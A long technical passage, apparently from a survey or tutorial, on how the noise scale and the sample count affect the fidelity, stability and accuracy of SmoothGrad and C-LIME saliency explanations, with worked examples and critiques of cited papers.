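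The choice of perturbation I determines how local the measure is. The perturbation can be Gaussian noise around x, the whole difference between x and a baseline such as a black image, or the removal of a random square patch. Yeh and colleagues show that when it changes one feature at a time by a vanishing amount, the best explanation is the plain gradient. Gradient fidelity is therefore the limit of neighbourhood fidelity as the neighbourhood shrinks to a point.

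Their Proposition 2.1 gives the best explanation for any I. Written without integrals of gradients, it is

w* = (E[IIᵀ])⁻¹ · E[I · (f(x) − f(x − I))]

For Gaussian I with mean zero and standard deviation s, the matrix E[IIᵀ] is s² times the identity. Substituting I = −ε, and using the fact that ε averages to zero, leaves

w* = E[ε · f(x + ε)] / s²

This is the covariance formula for SmoothGrad and C-LIME with σ = s. The paper describes its general solution as a smoothing operation reminiscent of SmoothGrad, and in this case the solution is exactly SmoothGrad for any model without jumps.

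### The cost of a mismatched scale

Suppose an analyst makes an explanation at noise scale σ but uses it in a neighbourhood of scale s. Let w_σ be that explanation and w_s the one made at scale s, both with enough samples to ignore sampling error. A short calculation gives the exact loss of fidelity from using w_σ instead of w_s.

1. Split the model's output over the neighbourhood into its best-fitting line and a remainder: f(x + ε) = F(x; s) + w_sᵀε + r(ε). Because the line is the least-squares fit, r has mean zero and is uncorrelated with every feature of ε.
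2. Keep the intercept F(x; s), which is best for any slopes, but predict with w_σ. The prediction error is (w_σ − w_s)ᵀε − r(ε).
3. Square this and average. The cross term vanishes, since r is uncorrelated with ε. The features of ε are independent with variance s², so the first term contributes s² · ‖w_σ − w_s‖².

The result is

mean squared error of w_σ at scale s = E[r²] + s² · ‖w_σ − w_s‖²

The first term comes from the model's curvature over the neighbourhood, and no linear explanation can avoid it. The second term is never negative and is zero at σ = s, so no other noise scale can do better than s, the scale at which the explanation should be faithful. Infidelity gives the same ranking, because forcing the line through f(x) only adds (F(x; s) − f(x))², which does not depend on w.

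The rippled line f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(20x) shows how large the second term can get. The table gives the R² of four of its slopes at x = 0 in four neighbourhoods.

| Neighbourhood scale s | Slope from σ = 0 (3.00) | Slope from σ = 0.05 (2.21) | Slope from σ = 0.1 (1.27) | Slope from σ = 0.2 (1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | −0.67 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
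| 0.2 | −2.66 | −0.42 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

In the bottom row, the output has a variance of about 0.045 over this neighbourhood, and the ripple leaves an unavoidable error of 0.005. The smoothed slope has only that error, which gives an R² of 0.89. The exact gradient adds a mismatch error of 0.2² · (3 − 1)² = 0.16, more than three times the variance, so its R² is about −2.7, which is worse than predicting no change at all. The order is reversed in the top row, where the exact gradient is almost perfect and the slope smoothed at σ = 0.2 has an R² of 0.56.

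The choice of input is the only reason too much smoothing may look like the safer mistake in the table. At x = 0.157, where smoothing changes the slope from −1 to +1, the slope computed at σ = 0.2 has an R² of about −3.2 in a neighbourhood of scale 0.01.

When σ and s are both small compared with the model's ripples, the smoothed explanation w_σ is closer to w_s than the plain gradient is whenever σ is below √2 · s. This is because the leading smoothing error is of order σ², so w_σ ≈ ∇f(x) + σ²v for some vector v. The distance from w_σ to w_s is then about |σ² − s²| · ‖v‖, and the distance from the plain gradient to w_s is about s² · ‖v‖. An analyst who overshoots the right scale by up to about 40% therefore still does better than one who does not smooth. The rule fails for larger scales, and it does not distinguish the two explanations when v is zero.

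R² can be low at σ = s because no linear explanation works at any scale, so a low value does not mean that the noise scale is wrong. For f(x) = x² at x = 0, the best line is flat for every σ, so R² is always 0 and changing σ will not help.

The identity also assumes that every feature changes by the same typical amount. For other distributions of I, the infidelity added by using w instead of w*, the best explanation for that I, becomes (w − w*)ᵀ E[IIᵀ] (w − w*). If the question is about a change of £5,000 in income and two years in age, no single σ in raw units will match both changes. Dividing each feature by the size of its change before adding the noise restores the simple form.

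### Agreement with features that matter

The most direct test of an explanation is to build a model that relies on a known feature and see whether the explanation points to it. Yeh and colleagues ran such a test using images with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one network with the animal picture randomized in 60% of the images, which made it rely on the caption, and another with no pictures randomized, which relied on the picture. Sixteen participants then saw explanations of both networks' predictions and judged which half each network used.

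| Explanation | Infidelity | Share of correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Explanation with the lowest infidelity | 0.00 | 0.88 |

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to x. With 16 people and two networks, each explanation received 32 judgements, so the reported rates match 15, 16, 17 and 28 correct answers. Smoothing lowered infidelity by almost a third but added only one correct answer, and participants with SmoothGrad did no better than chance. The explanation that helped was optimised to minimise infidelity for removing the left or right half of the image, which is what participants were asked about. The authors read the table as evidence that infidelity tracks human judgement, but it more strongly supports the narrower claim that matching the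 perturbation to the question matters more than smoothing.

Most real models have no planted feature, so researchers often use removal tests instead. A deletion test removes features from the input, starting with those that scored highest, and records how fast the output falls. An insertion test starts from a blank input and adds the features back in the same order. If the explanation is good, the output should fall quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion.

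Removing a feature means moving it from its current value to a baseline, often zero, and that move can be much larger than σ. Smoothing may bring the explanation closer to the effect of the move or take it further away:

- On the rippled line at x = 0.157, moving x to zero lowers the output by 0.157. The plain slope of −1 wrongly implies that the output would rise. The smoothed slope of about +1 predicts the drop correctly.
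- For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁³ + 2x₂ at the point (1, 1), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 1, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 2. The plain gradient scores the features 3 and 2, so it ranks them the wrong way round. SmoothGrad scores them 3 + 3σ² and 2, which makes the mistake worse at every σ.

Removal tests also have weaknesses. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that the result depends on the baseline and the order of removal, and that an image with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data. The model's output on such an image may change more because the image is unusual than because the missing pixels were important. Retraining the model on images with the pixels removed can address this, but it takes a lot of computation and produces a different model from the one being explained.

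The same change to an explanation method can improve fidelity on one metric and worsen it on another. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tests MeTFA, a procedure for making existing attribution methods more stable. For two image methods, ScoreCAM and RISE, MeTFA made the insertion and deletion scores slightly worse and left a combined score about the same. On robust versions of the metrics, which the paper introduces, the scores clearly improved. MeTFA is not SmoothGrad, so these results are only indirect evidence about σ, but they do show that "removal-tested" is too vague to describe a measure of fidelity.

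Another check is whether an explanation changes when the model does, as it should. Yeh and colleagues randomized the weights in the last layer of an image network and computed the rank correlation between the maps before and after, where a lower correlation is better. SmoothGrad lowered the correlation from 0.17 to 0.10 when the maps kept their signs, but raised it from 0.57 to 0.62 when they showed absolute values. The choice between signed and absolute values affected the correlation far more than smoothing did.

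### What smoothing buys between retrained networks

Ye and Farnia ran the most detailed experiments on what a user gains by accepting lower gradient fidelity. They split the training data into two disjoint parts and trained one network on each, because testing their theory directly would have required retraining a network many times, changing one training example each time. For ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, they trained two ResNet50 networks on 500,000 images each. They explained the same test images with both networks, using a relative noise level of 15% and 100 noisy copies per map.

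They compared the two maps using two scores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) measures how alike two images look in local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images. The other score takes the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each map and divides the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one. They also compared ResNet50 networks trained with different recipes, and networks with different architectures, including Swin-T (a transformer) and ConvNeXt-T (a newer convolutional network). The table shows some of their results.

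| What differs between the networks | Explanation | SSIM, plain → smoothed | Top-500 overlap, plain → smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Gradient | 0.163 → 0.227 | 0.061 → 0.122 |
| Training data | Integrated Gradients | 0.270 → 0.326 | 0.085 → 0.163 |
| Training data | Grad-CAM | 0.872 → 0.846 | 0.110 → 0.158 |
| Training recipe | Gradient | 0.150 → 0.179 | 0.050 → 0.092 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | Gradient | 0.095 → 0.140 | 0.025 → 0.068 |
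| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Gradient | 0.201 → 0.201 | 0.047 → 0.100 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Integrated Gradients | 0.268 → 0.242 | 0.053 → 0.121 |

Overlap rose in all 16 of Ye and Farnia's comparisons. SSIM rose in 13, stayed the same in one and fell in two. One fall was for Grad-CAM, which highlights coarse regions using a layer inside the network. Its maps already consist of similar-looking blocks, and Ye and Farnia explain the fall by noting that smoothing sometimes changes one network's map a lot and the other's very little. The other fall was for Integrated Gradients between Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, and they give no specific reason for it. Overlap more than doubled in that comparison, so whether smoothing appears to help can depend on the score used.

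Smoothing doubles the overlap for the plain gradient, from 0.061 to 0.122, but the overlap is still small. These values correspond to about 57 and 109 shared pixels out of 500. Even after smoothing, two networks with the same architecture and the same kind of training data disagree about nearly four fifths of the most important pixels. Smoothing makes an explanation more reproducible, but at this noise level not enough for someone to read individual pixels as facts about the data.

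Neither these comparisons nor the paper's fidelity experiments measure how well a smoothed map predicts either network's outputs. The "stability-fidelity trade-off" in the paper's title is therefore between stability and fidelity to the gradient only, and an analyst who wants fidelity over a wider neighbourhood may improve both stability and fidelity by smoothing.

### Whether smoothing costs fidelity

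Yeh and colleagues argue that making an explanation more stable need not make it less faithful. They measured fidelity by infidelity, which is lower for more faithful explanations, and stability by max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by a limited amount. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, averaging the gradient over nearby inputs cut max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Stability and fidelity improved together, which would be impossible if fidelity meant closeness to the plain gradient.

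The details limit how far this result carries over to SmoothGrad with Gaussian noise:

- They drew the nearby inputs uniformly, with each pixel moving by at most 0.2, not from a Gaussian. The standard deviation of that noise is about 0.115.
- For this test, the change I turned the digit into a noisy black image. The outputs to be predicted therefore lay around a blank image, not around the digit. SmoothGrad is not the best explanation for such an I at any σ, and the explanation that is best reached an infidelity of 0.51.
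- They rescaled every map by whatever factor gave it the lowest infidelity. This compares the directions of the maps and ignores their sizes. On a function of one feature, every nonzero slope would get the same score.

The improvement was also much smaller on other datasets. For explanations multiplied by the input, smoothing the gradient lowered infidelity from 15.99 to 13.94 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and from 0.25 to 0.24 on ImageNet.

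Their experiment with different amounts of smoothing is more informative. As they widened the averaging region on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity first fell and then rose. The mismatch identity leads us to expect an infidelity curve of this shape, but it doesn't predict where the minimum lies because the experiment uses a blank-image perturbation. Smoothing improves both stability and fidelity up to the minimum, after which further smoothing improves stability but reduces fidelity.

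The paper also offers a theorem, which is weaker than its summary. Theorem 4.2 bounds the infidelity of the smoothed explanation by

C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × (average infidelity of the unsmoothed explanations around x)

C₂ is at most 1, and is small when the errors of neighbouring explanations cancel on averaging. C₁ is small when the model's response to I varies little between nearby inputs, compared with the errors of the explanations. The theorem allows C₁ up to 1/√2 (about 0.71), but the proof works only for C₁ below 1/4. At 1/4 the denominator is zero, and above 1/4 the bound is negative, which no average of squares can satisfy. Applying the triangle inequality to the root-mean-square errors instead gives the factor C₂/(1 − √C₁)², which is tighter and holds for any C₁ below 1.

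Even with this repair, the theorem gives a condition under which smoothing helps but does not show that ordinary networks meet it. It also compares the smoothed explanation at x with the average unsmoothed explanation nearby, not with the unsmoothed explanation at x. Yeh and colleagues say that the two unsmoothed explanations usually have very similar infidelity.

In contrast, *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (Tan and Tian, 2023) reports a proof that SmoothGrad trades faithfulness for robustness, with supporting experiments on six explanation methods and four network backbones. The paper claims that an explanation may become less faithful as it becomes more robust. Its abstract does not define faithfulness, but the claim is true in two senses of the word. Gradient fidelity starts to fall as soon as σ rises above zero, while neighbourhood fidelity starts to fall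 once σ exceeds the scale of the question. The second sense is compatible with the MNIST curve.

Tan and Tian also state that a robust model gives robust explanations for free. The mismatch identity suggests why choosing σ should matter less for such a model. If the gradient has Lipschitz constant β, then drawing the noise for both scales from the same standard normal vector z gives

‖w_σ − w_s‖ ≤ E‖∇f(x + σz) − ∇f(x + sz)‖ ≤ β · |σ − s| · √d

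where d is the number of features. When β is small, explanations made at different scales nearly coincide, and a mismatch costs little. Yeh and colleagues have data that fit this. They compared an ordinary MNIST network with one that had undergone adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause mistakes and tends to make gradients smoother. Smoothing the gradient lowered infidelity by 22% on the ordinary network (2.42 to 1.88), but by only 3% on the robust one (0.36 to 0.35).

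*On Smoothed Explanations* (Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2022) evaluated several smoothing approaches on several properties and found that smoothed explanations were better than the plain gradient in some settings and worse in others. The paper's abstract does not name the properties, but at least one must be something other than gradient fidelity, because no smoothed explanation can match the plain gradient better than the gradient itself does. The paper also found that smoothed explanations mainly resisted attacks that add a small disturbance to the input, but attacks that combined such a disturbance with other kinds of change could still manipulate them.

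The positive and negative results mostly do not contradict each other. Smoothing always risks gradient fidelity. It improves neighbourhood fidelity when the plain gradient is too local for the question, and harms it when the smoothed explanation is too broad. Anyone who cites one of these papers for or against smoothing should first check that its measure fits their question.

### Choosing a meaning for the task

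Ye and Farnia suggest using high fidelity to debug a misclassification and high stability to learn about the data. This is a sensible starting point, but by "high fidelity" they mean a σ near zero, which suits only some debugging.

Suppose a network mislabels one photograph and an engineer wants to know why. Stability across retraining has little value here, because the cause may be a quirk of this network that another training run would not reproduce. The right σ depends on what the engineer plans to do with the answer. If the engineer suspects that an imperceptible disturbance changed the prediction, the plain gradient is the right standard because the question concerns tiny changes. If the plan is to brighten the image or add moderate noise and see whether the label changes, the size of that edit sets s, and σ should match it. If the engineer suspects one identifiable object, such as a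 caption, covering it and rerunning the model is better than inferring its effect from a map at any σ.

Similarly, a loan applicant may ask what would change the decision. The relevant changes are the ones the applicant could make, which are much larger than an infinitesimal step and differ from feature to feature, so it makes sense to judge the explanation by its neighbourhood fidelity at those sizes. The explanation still describes an average effect over the neighbourhood, so the analyst should run the model on the specific change before promising the applicant a different decision.

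When the goal is to learn about the data, the network is only a means to that end. Ye and Farnia cite work that used saliency maps to find the region of a retinal photograph associated with anaemia. A pattern that disappears after retraining on other patients is poor evidence about anaemia, even if the map describes the first network faithfully. This favours a larger σ, as long as increasing it keeps making the maps more stable under retraining.

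Stability alone is not enough for this purpose. As Yeh and colleagues note, an explanation that gives the same scores for every input is perfectly stable and useless. Explanations of retrained networks can also agree because the networks' training data share a flaw. If two networks were trained on images with reliable captions and unreliable pictures, the explanations for both would highlight the caption, which reflects how the dataset was made rather than how birds differ from frogs. An analyst with a scientific question therefore needs evidence of neighbourhood fidelity at a stated s as well as retraining stability, and should check the highlighted features against data collected in another way.

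## How many samples a given noise scale needs

So far, the explanation at noise scale σ has meant an expected value over the noise. In practice, a program estimates that value from n noisy copies of the input, and the error depends on both n and σ.

A small neighbourhood needs few samples if the model is smooth and noise-free and the estimator is well chosen, because the model hardly varies inside it. In other cases, a small σ is the hardest setting. With a slope of 2 and σ = 0.01, a typical noisy copy changes the output by only 0.02. Rounding or randomness in the output can hide a change that small, and a penalty in the fit can suppress it. If the model is flat around the input, the output doesn't change at all.

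### Three estimators of the same slope

Let w be the gradient of the smoothed function at x. There are at least three ways to estimate it: the *averaged gradients* of SmoothGrad, the *least-squares* fit of C-LIME with its intercept, and the *uncentred average*

(1/(nσ²)) · Σₖ f(x + εₖ) · εₖ

The uncentred average multiplies each output by the noise that produced it, and follows directly from the covariance formula. All three estimates converge to w as n grows if f has no jumps, but their errors at a given n differ greatly. The table shows the typical error with 1,000 noisy copies for f(x) = (1 + x)² at x = 0, where w is 2 at every σ.

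| σ | Averaged gradients | Least squares | Uncentred average | Same average after subtracting f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.001 | 3.2 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The error in a gradient averaged over n copies is the standard deviation of the gradient across copies, divided by √n. For a smooth model and small σ, the gradient varies by about σ times the second derivatives, so the error is proportional to σ/√n. In the example, the gradient at a copy is 2 + 2ε, so the error is 2σ/√n.

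**Least squares.** Split the output into its best-fitting line and a remainder, f(x + ε) = b + wᵀε + r(ε). The fit recovers the line exactly, so only r causes error. For large n, the error in the slope of feature i has standard deviation

√E[εᵢ² · r²] / (σ²√n)

which is roughly the typical size of r divided by σ√n. In a smooth model r is mostly curvature and its size is proportional to σ². Dividing by σ leaves an error proportional to σ/√n, as with averaged gradients. In the example it is about 1.6 times as large.

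**The uncentred average** has no intercept to absorb the constant part of the output, so the whole output f takes the place of r in the error. When σ is small, the error is about |f|/(σ√n). With f = 1, σ = 0.01 and n = 1,000, that is 1/(0.01 × 31.6) ≈ 3.2, which is larger than the slope. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take a million copies.

Berahas, Choromanski and colleagues (2019), in *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization*, point out that the variance of the uncentred average grows without bound as σ goes to zero, and that subtracting f(x) from each output prevents this. The corrected average still doesn't become more accurate as σ shrinks. For a linear model with d features, its error from n samples is √((d + 1)/n) times the length of w at every σ, whereas least squares is exact once n exceeds d.

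Their experiments on 69 standard test functions, without output noise, show the same pattern. A linear function fitted to f(x) and d further points in Gaussian directions had a typical relative error of 0.8% at σ = 10⁻⁵ and 0.002% at σ = 10⁻⁸. The corrected average, with eight times as many samples, had errors of 50% at σ = 10⁻⁵ and 36% at σ = 10⁻⁸, where the formula predicts about 35%.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, use the uncentred output-times-noise average to explain image models that they can query but not differentiate. They recommend a small σ so that the expected map approaches the plain gradient, but with this estimator a small σ also increases the variance, which they name as a main difficulty.

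Their remedy is to add noise only inside a randomly placed rectangle that covers each pixel with probability q. They show that this lowers the variance if each pixel receives noise as often as it would without the rectangle, but that requires 1/q times as many model runs. With the same number of runs, the error from the constant part of the output rises to |f|/(σ√(qn)). Subtracting f(x) would remove that error and require only one extra run.

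*On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2023) bases its explainer on the same kind of average but draws the noise in mirrored pairs, ε and −ε, so the constant part of the output cancels within each pair.

### The cost of many features

Averaged gradients have another advantage over least squares when there are many features. For a model with constant second derivatives Hᵢⱼ, the variances of the two estimates of feature i's score are

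- averaged gradients: (σ²/n) · Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ²
- least squares: (σ²/n) · (2 · Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ² + ½ · Σₖⱼ Hₖⱼ²)

The last sum runs over every pair of features, so curvature anywhere in the model adds error to every least-squares score. If all d features have equally large second derivatives, least squares needs d/2 + 2 times as many copies for the same accuracy. That is 9.5 times as many for 15 features and about 75,000 for a 224 by 224 colour image. Least squares also has no unique solution with fewer than d + 1 copies.

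This fits what Agarwal and colleagues found when they measured how much explanations changed between neighbouring inputs. SmoothGrad stabilized with fewer copies than C-LIME, in some cases as few as 200. Computing a gradient takes more computation than computing an output, but for a large image it takes far less than 75,000 times as much.

### Noisy outputs

Suppose each output carries independent random noise with standard deviation τ, for example because the model samples at random when it runs. The noise becomes part of the remainder r, and its size doesn't shrink with σ. It therefore adds an error of

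τ/(σ√n)

to each least-squares slope. Halving σ now requires four times as many copies for the same error. With τ = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the least-squares errors in the table become about 0.03, 0.01 and 0.1, so the middle σ has the smallest error. Averaged gradients escape this term if the noise is simply added to the output, because it has no gradient with respect to the input.

Berahas and colleagues prove a bound with both effects. For a line fitted through f(x) and d points at distance σ in perpendicular directions, the distance from the true gradient is at most

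√d · Lσ/2 + 2√d · e/σ

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient and e is the largest possible noise in an output. The bound is smallest at σ = 2√(e/L). *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) has the same conflict in its bounds on the squared error, with a noise term proportional to 1/σ² and a smoothing term that grows with σ.

These results give the best σ for estimating the gradient at the input. If the question is about changes of size s, the analyst should keep σ = s and reduce the sampling noise in the estimate by increasing n.

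*OptiLIME* (2020) argues from regression theory that LIME's coefficients should become more stable as the kernel width grows, because they vary less when the inputs are more spread out. Its experiments agree. This seems to conflict with the faster convergence that Agarwal and colleagues saw at smaller σ², but the regression rule treats the size of r as fixed, while in a smooth model r shrinks faster than σ. A narrow LIME kernel also gives most samples very little weight, which C-LIME avoids.

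If an interface reports probabilities to two decimal places and the true output moves by less than 0.005, every copy may return the same number. Unlike with random noise, more copies would not help, because rounding has turned a smooth model into a step function.

### What the sample-size bounds guarantee

Agarwal and colleagues give two theoretical bounds on n. For SmoothGrad, their Proposition 1 states that the estimate is within a distance e of its expected value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

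n ≥ C · (M/e)² · ln(d/δ)

Here M is the greatest length of the gradient and C is an unspecified constant. The noise scale is absent because no gradient is longer than M, however far the copies spread. (The printed proof handles one feature at a time and seems to lose a factor of d, but standard results for averages of bounded vectors support the statement.)

Theorem 3 covers C-LIME for a model with outputs between −1 and 1. It requires

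n ≥ C · d · ln(d/δ) / min(eσ², eσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖, 1/σ²)²

This bound grows as σ⁻⁶ when σ is small and as σ⁴ when σ is large. For a typical company in the bankruptcy data (15 standardised features, ‖x‖ ≈ 3.9) and e = 0.1, reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the required n by a million, whereas the experiments showed the reverse.

A worst-case bound can be correct and still suggest the wrong trend for a particular model. Theorem 3 assumes only that the outputs are bounded, so it has to cover models that oscillate wildly at scales far below σ. Such a model acts like noise with τ near 1 in a least-squares fit. The small networks in the experiments were smooth, and their remainder shrank as σ decreased.

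The proof loosens the bound further. Least squares multiplies an inverse matrix, which grows as σ shrinks, by a covariance, which shrinks with σ. The proof bounds these factors separately and so loses the cancellation between them. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that their worst-case treatment of the inverse matrix makes the bound loose. Even for the most erratic bounded model, a large-sample calculation gives an error of order 1/(σ√n), so n needs to grow only as σ⁻² to keep the error fixed.

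The theorem has two further problems:

- The proof analyses a line without an intercept, which is why ‖x‖ appears. For the constant function f = 1 at x = 1 with σ = 0.1, such a line has slope 0.99, while C-LIME correctly returns 0. At x = 0 the bound demands infinitely many samples.
- The growth at large σ has no visible source in the proof. Where the theorem has a term that makes n grow as σ⁴, the corresponding step in the appendix asks for n ≥ C · ln(d/δ)/σ⁴, which falls as σ grows.

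The same caution applies to similar bounds for standard LIME. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) says its bound controls the error poorly when there are many features or the kernel is narrow. Its convergence rate is slightly better than in earlier results for tables and text, but the paper attributes this to an artifact of the proof and advises against using fewer samples for images. Bounds like these show that the estimates converge, but they are a poor way to choose n.

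### A step at distance 0.5

Consider a model of one feature that outputs 0 up to a threshold and 1 beyond it, with the input 0.5 below the threshold. The expected C-LIME slope is the noise density at the threshold:

w = exp(−0.5²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))

| σ | Expected slope | Share of copies past the step | Copies needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000015 | 1 in 3.5 million | about 350 million |
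| 0.5 | 0.48 | 16% | about 210 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 40% | about 60 |

The slope peaks when σ equals the distance to the step. Few copies cross the step when σ is smaller, and although many cross when it is larger, the larger σ spreads the same rise of 1 over a wider range.

With σ = 0.1 and 1,000 copies, there is a 99.97% chance that no copy crosses. The fitted slope and all the residuals are then exactly 0, so any standard error computed from the residuals is also 0. If one copy does cross, the fitted slope is about 0.05, roughly 3,500 times its expected value. The estimate is right on average only because these rare, large overestimates balance the zeros.

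The usual estimate of 0 is very accurate in absolute terms, since the expected slope is 0.000015. It also correctly implies that changes of about 0.1 almost never affect the output. But it doesn't reveal the threshold half a unit away. If the user wants to know about changes that large, the remedy is to increase σ rather than draw 350 million samples.

### Random forests and other piecewise-constant models

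A random forest averages many decision trees, so its output is a sum of steps. Along one feature, the expected C-LIME slope is the sum of the step heights, each multiplied by the noise density at that step. Steps much more than 3σ away from the input being explained contribute almost nothing.

Suppose a random forest scores a loan applicant who earns £30,000, and the nearest split on income is at £32,000. With σ = £500 for income, about one perturbed copy in 32,000 crosses the split. With 1,000 copies, the explanation will probably show income as irrelevant, although a raise of £2,000 might change the decision. That result is misleading for someone asking about a raise, because it only describes changes of about £500. The distance to the nearest split helps interpret a zero attribution, but it shouldn't set σ, because each feature has different splits and σ should depend on the size of change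 the reader is asking about.

Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *S-LIME* that LIME with a kernel width of 0.1 gave every feature a coefficient of zero when explaining a random forest that classified wines. They traced the failure to the kernel, which had put nearly all the weight on the input itself. Their alternative, S-LIME (smoothed LIME), removes the kernel. For tabular data, it draws equally weighted Gaussian samples, as C-LIME does, but limits the number of features in the explanation.

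This solves the problem of the weights but not the problem of the steps. Gaudel and colleagues note that S-LIME still returns zeros for a forest when σ is small enough, and suggest a larger σ or a rule-based explanation. But a linear model can fit a forest poorly at every σ. With σ chosen to give the highest average R², S-LIME reached 0.97 and 0.79 for small neural networks on two tabular datasets, but only 0.62 and 0.30 for random forests with the same limits on features.

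### How a penalty shrinks the coefficients

Many LIME-style tools fit the line by ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. Suppose the program minimises the mean squared error plus λ · ‖w‖². In the one-feature case, setting the derivative to zero turns wσ² = cov(a, f(a)) into w(σ² + λ) = cov(a, f(a)). Agarwal and colleagues prove the version for many features. Relative to the unpenalized slope, every coefficient shrinks by the factor

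σ²/(σ² + λ)

With λ = 0.01, the penalty shrinks each coefficient to 1% of its unpenalized value at σ = 0.01, 50% at σ = 0.1 and 99% at σ = 1. A linear model with a slope of 2 would appear to have slopes of 0.02, 1 and 1.98. Someone comparing these runs could conclude that the feature matters only over wide neighbourhoods, but the slopes differ only because the penalty is weaker relative to σ² when σ is larger.

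The ranking of features stays the same if they all receive noise of the same scale. Otherwise, the coefficients of features with less noise shrink more, which can change the ranking.

The penalty's effect depends on whether the program applies λ to the mean or the sum of the squared errors. LIME's default is λ = 1 on the sum, which equals λ = 1/n on the mean. With equal weights, the penalty then multiplies each coefficient by nσ²/(nσ² + 1). At n = 1,000 and σ = 0.01, this leaves only 9% of each coefficient, but the share rises with n. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that this default penalty vanishes in the large-sample limit. With LIME's kernel weights it vanishes more slowly, because the total weight replaces n. *GLIME* and *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) warn that the penalty can have a large effect when the kernel is narrow.

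A penalty on the mean is harder to notice, because the shrinkage stays the same as n grows, so the coefficients converge to the wrong values. Setting λ to zero is the simplest fix when n is well above the number of features.

### Doubling n until the explanation settles

Since the constants in the bounds are unknown and the error depends on the model, the practical way to choose n is to measure convergence, separately for each σ:

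1. Fix σ and turn off any penalty. Choose a starting n, such as 200, and for least squares make it several times the number of features.
2. Compute the explanation, add n new noisy copies to the existing ones, and compute it again from all 2n.
3. Measure the change as a share of the explanation's length. When the second run reuses the first n copies, the typical change is about equal to the error that remains at 2n.
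4. Keep doubling until the change stays below a chosen tolerance, such as 5%, twice in a row. One small change can be luck. If the ranking matters, continue until the gaps between the important scores are clearly larger than the error.
5. Start again for the next σ. In the step example, the sample size that suffices at σ = 0.5 is more than a million times too small at σ = 0.1.

The check should cover several inputs, because one may lie near a step or a sharp bend and another in a smooth region.

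Published methods partly automate the choice of sample count. *S-LIME* (2021), short for stabilized LIME, uses a hypothesis test to determine when it has enough samples. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) uses a small pilot run to estimate how many more samples would produce an uncertainty interval of the desired width. This works because the width shrinks as 1/√n. If 200 samples give an interval of width 0.4, a width of 0.1 should take about 3,200 in total.

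An explanation can also stop changing as samples are added before it converges. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias" and show that it affects averaged gradients when a continuous function has a very steep section. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 over a ramp of width 0.001 centred on the input, and σ = 0.5. The expected SmoothGrad score is 0.80, but only about one noisy copy in 1,250 lands on the ramp. The score is exactly 0 in 92% of runs with 100 copies and in 85% of runs with 200, so the doubling check would usually accept 0 as the answer.

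The problem is visible in the outputs, since about half are 0 and half are 1. For any function without jumps, the variance of the outputs over the noisy copies is at most σ² times the mean squared length of the gradient (the Gaussian Poincaré inequality). Here the outputs have a variance of 0.25 but the sampled gradients are all zero, so the sampled gradients must not reflect all of the function's change. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) uses a related comparison to decide when to trust averaged gradients in robot control. If the samples clearly violate the inequality, C-LIME is the safer estimator.

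If all the outputs are also identical, neither method has any signal. The analyst should report that no sampled change of this size affected the output, and use a larger σ only if the question concerns larger changes.

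## Setting the noise scale for averaged gradients

Many SmoothGrad users take σ from the original paper or keep their software's default, and neither reflects the size of the change they want explained. Researchers have also proposed ways to compute σ from the image or the model. Each method optimises some quantity, so the resulting σ is only useful to someone who cares about that quantity.

### The 10 to 20% rule

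Smilkov and colleagues used the Inception v3 network to make maps of five gazelle photographs at several noise levels, with 50 noisy copies per map. From these maps, they judged that a relative noise level of 10 to 20% balanced sharpness well against preserving the photograph's structure. They also noted that the ideal level depends on the image.

Smilkov and colleagues judged maps by visual coherence, meaning that the bright pixels lie on the object and not on the background. This standard favours maps that match what the viewer expects the network to use. If a network recognises gazelles by the grass around them, a map that correctly highlights the grass looks less coherent. The judgement also depends on how the maps are displayed. A few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest, which can make a map look almost entirely black, so Smilkov and colleagues capped the values at about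 the 99th percentile. A different cap might have changed which σ looked best.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports little change in the maps beyond 50 noisy copies of the input. At n = 50, the sampling error in each pixel's score is still about 14% (1/√50) of the standard deviation of that pixel's gradient across copies. This may be small enough for a picture but too large for ranking individual pixels.

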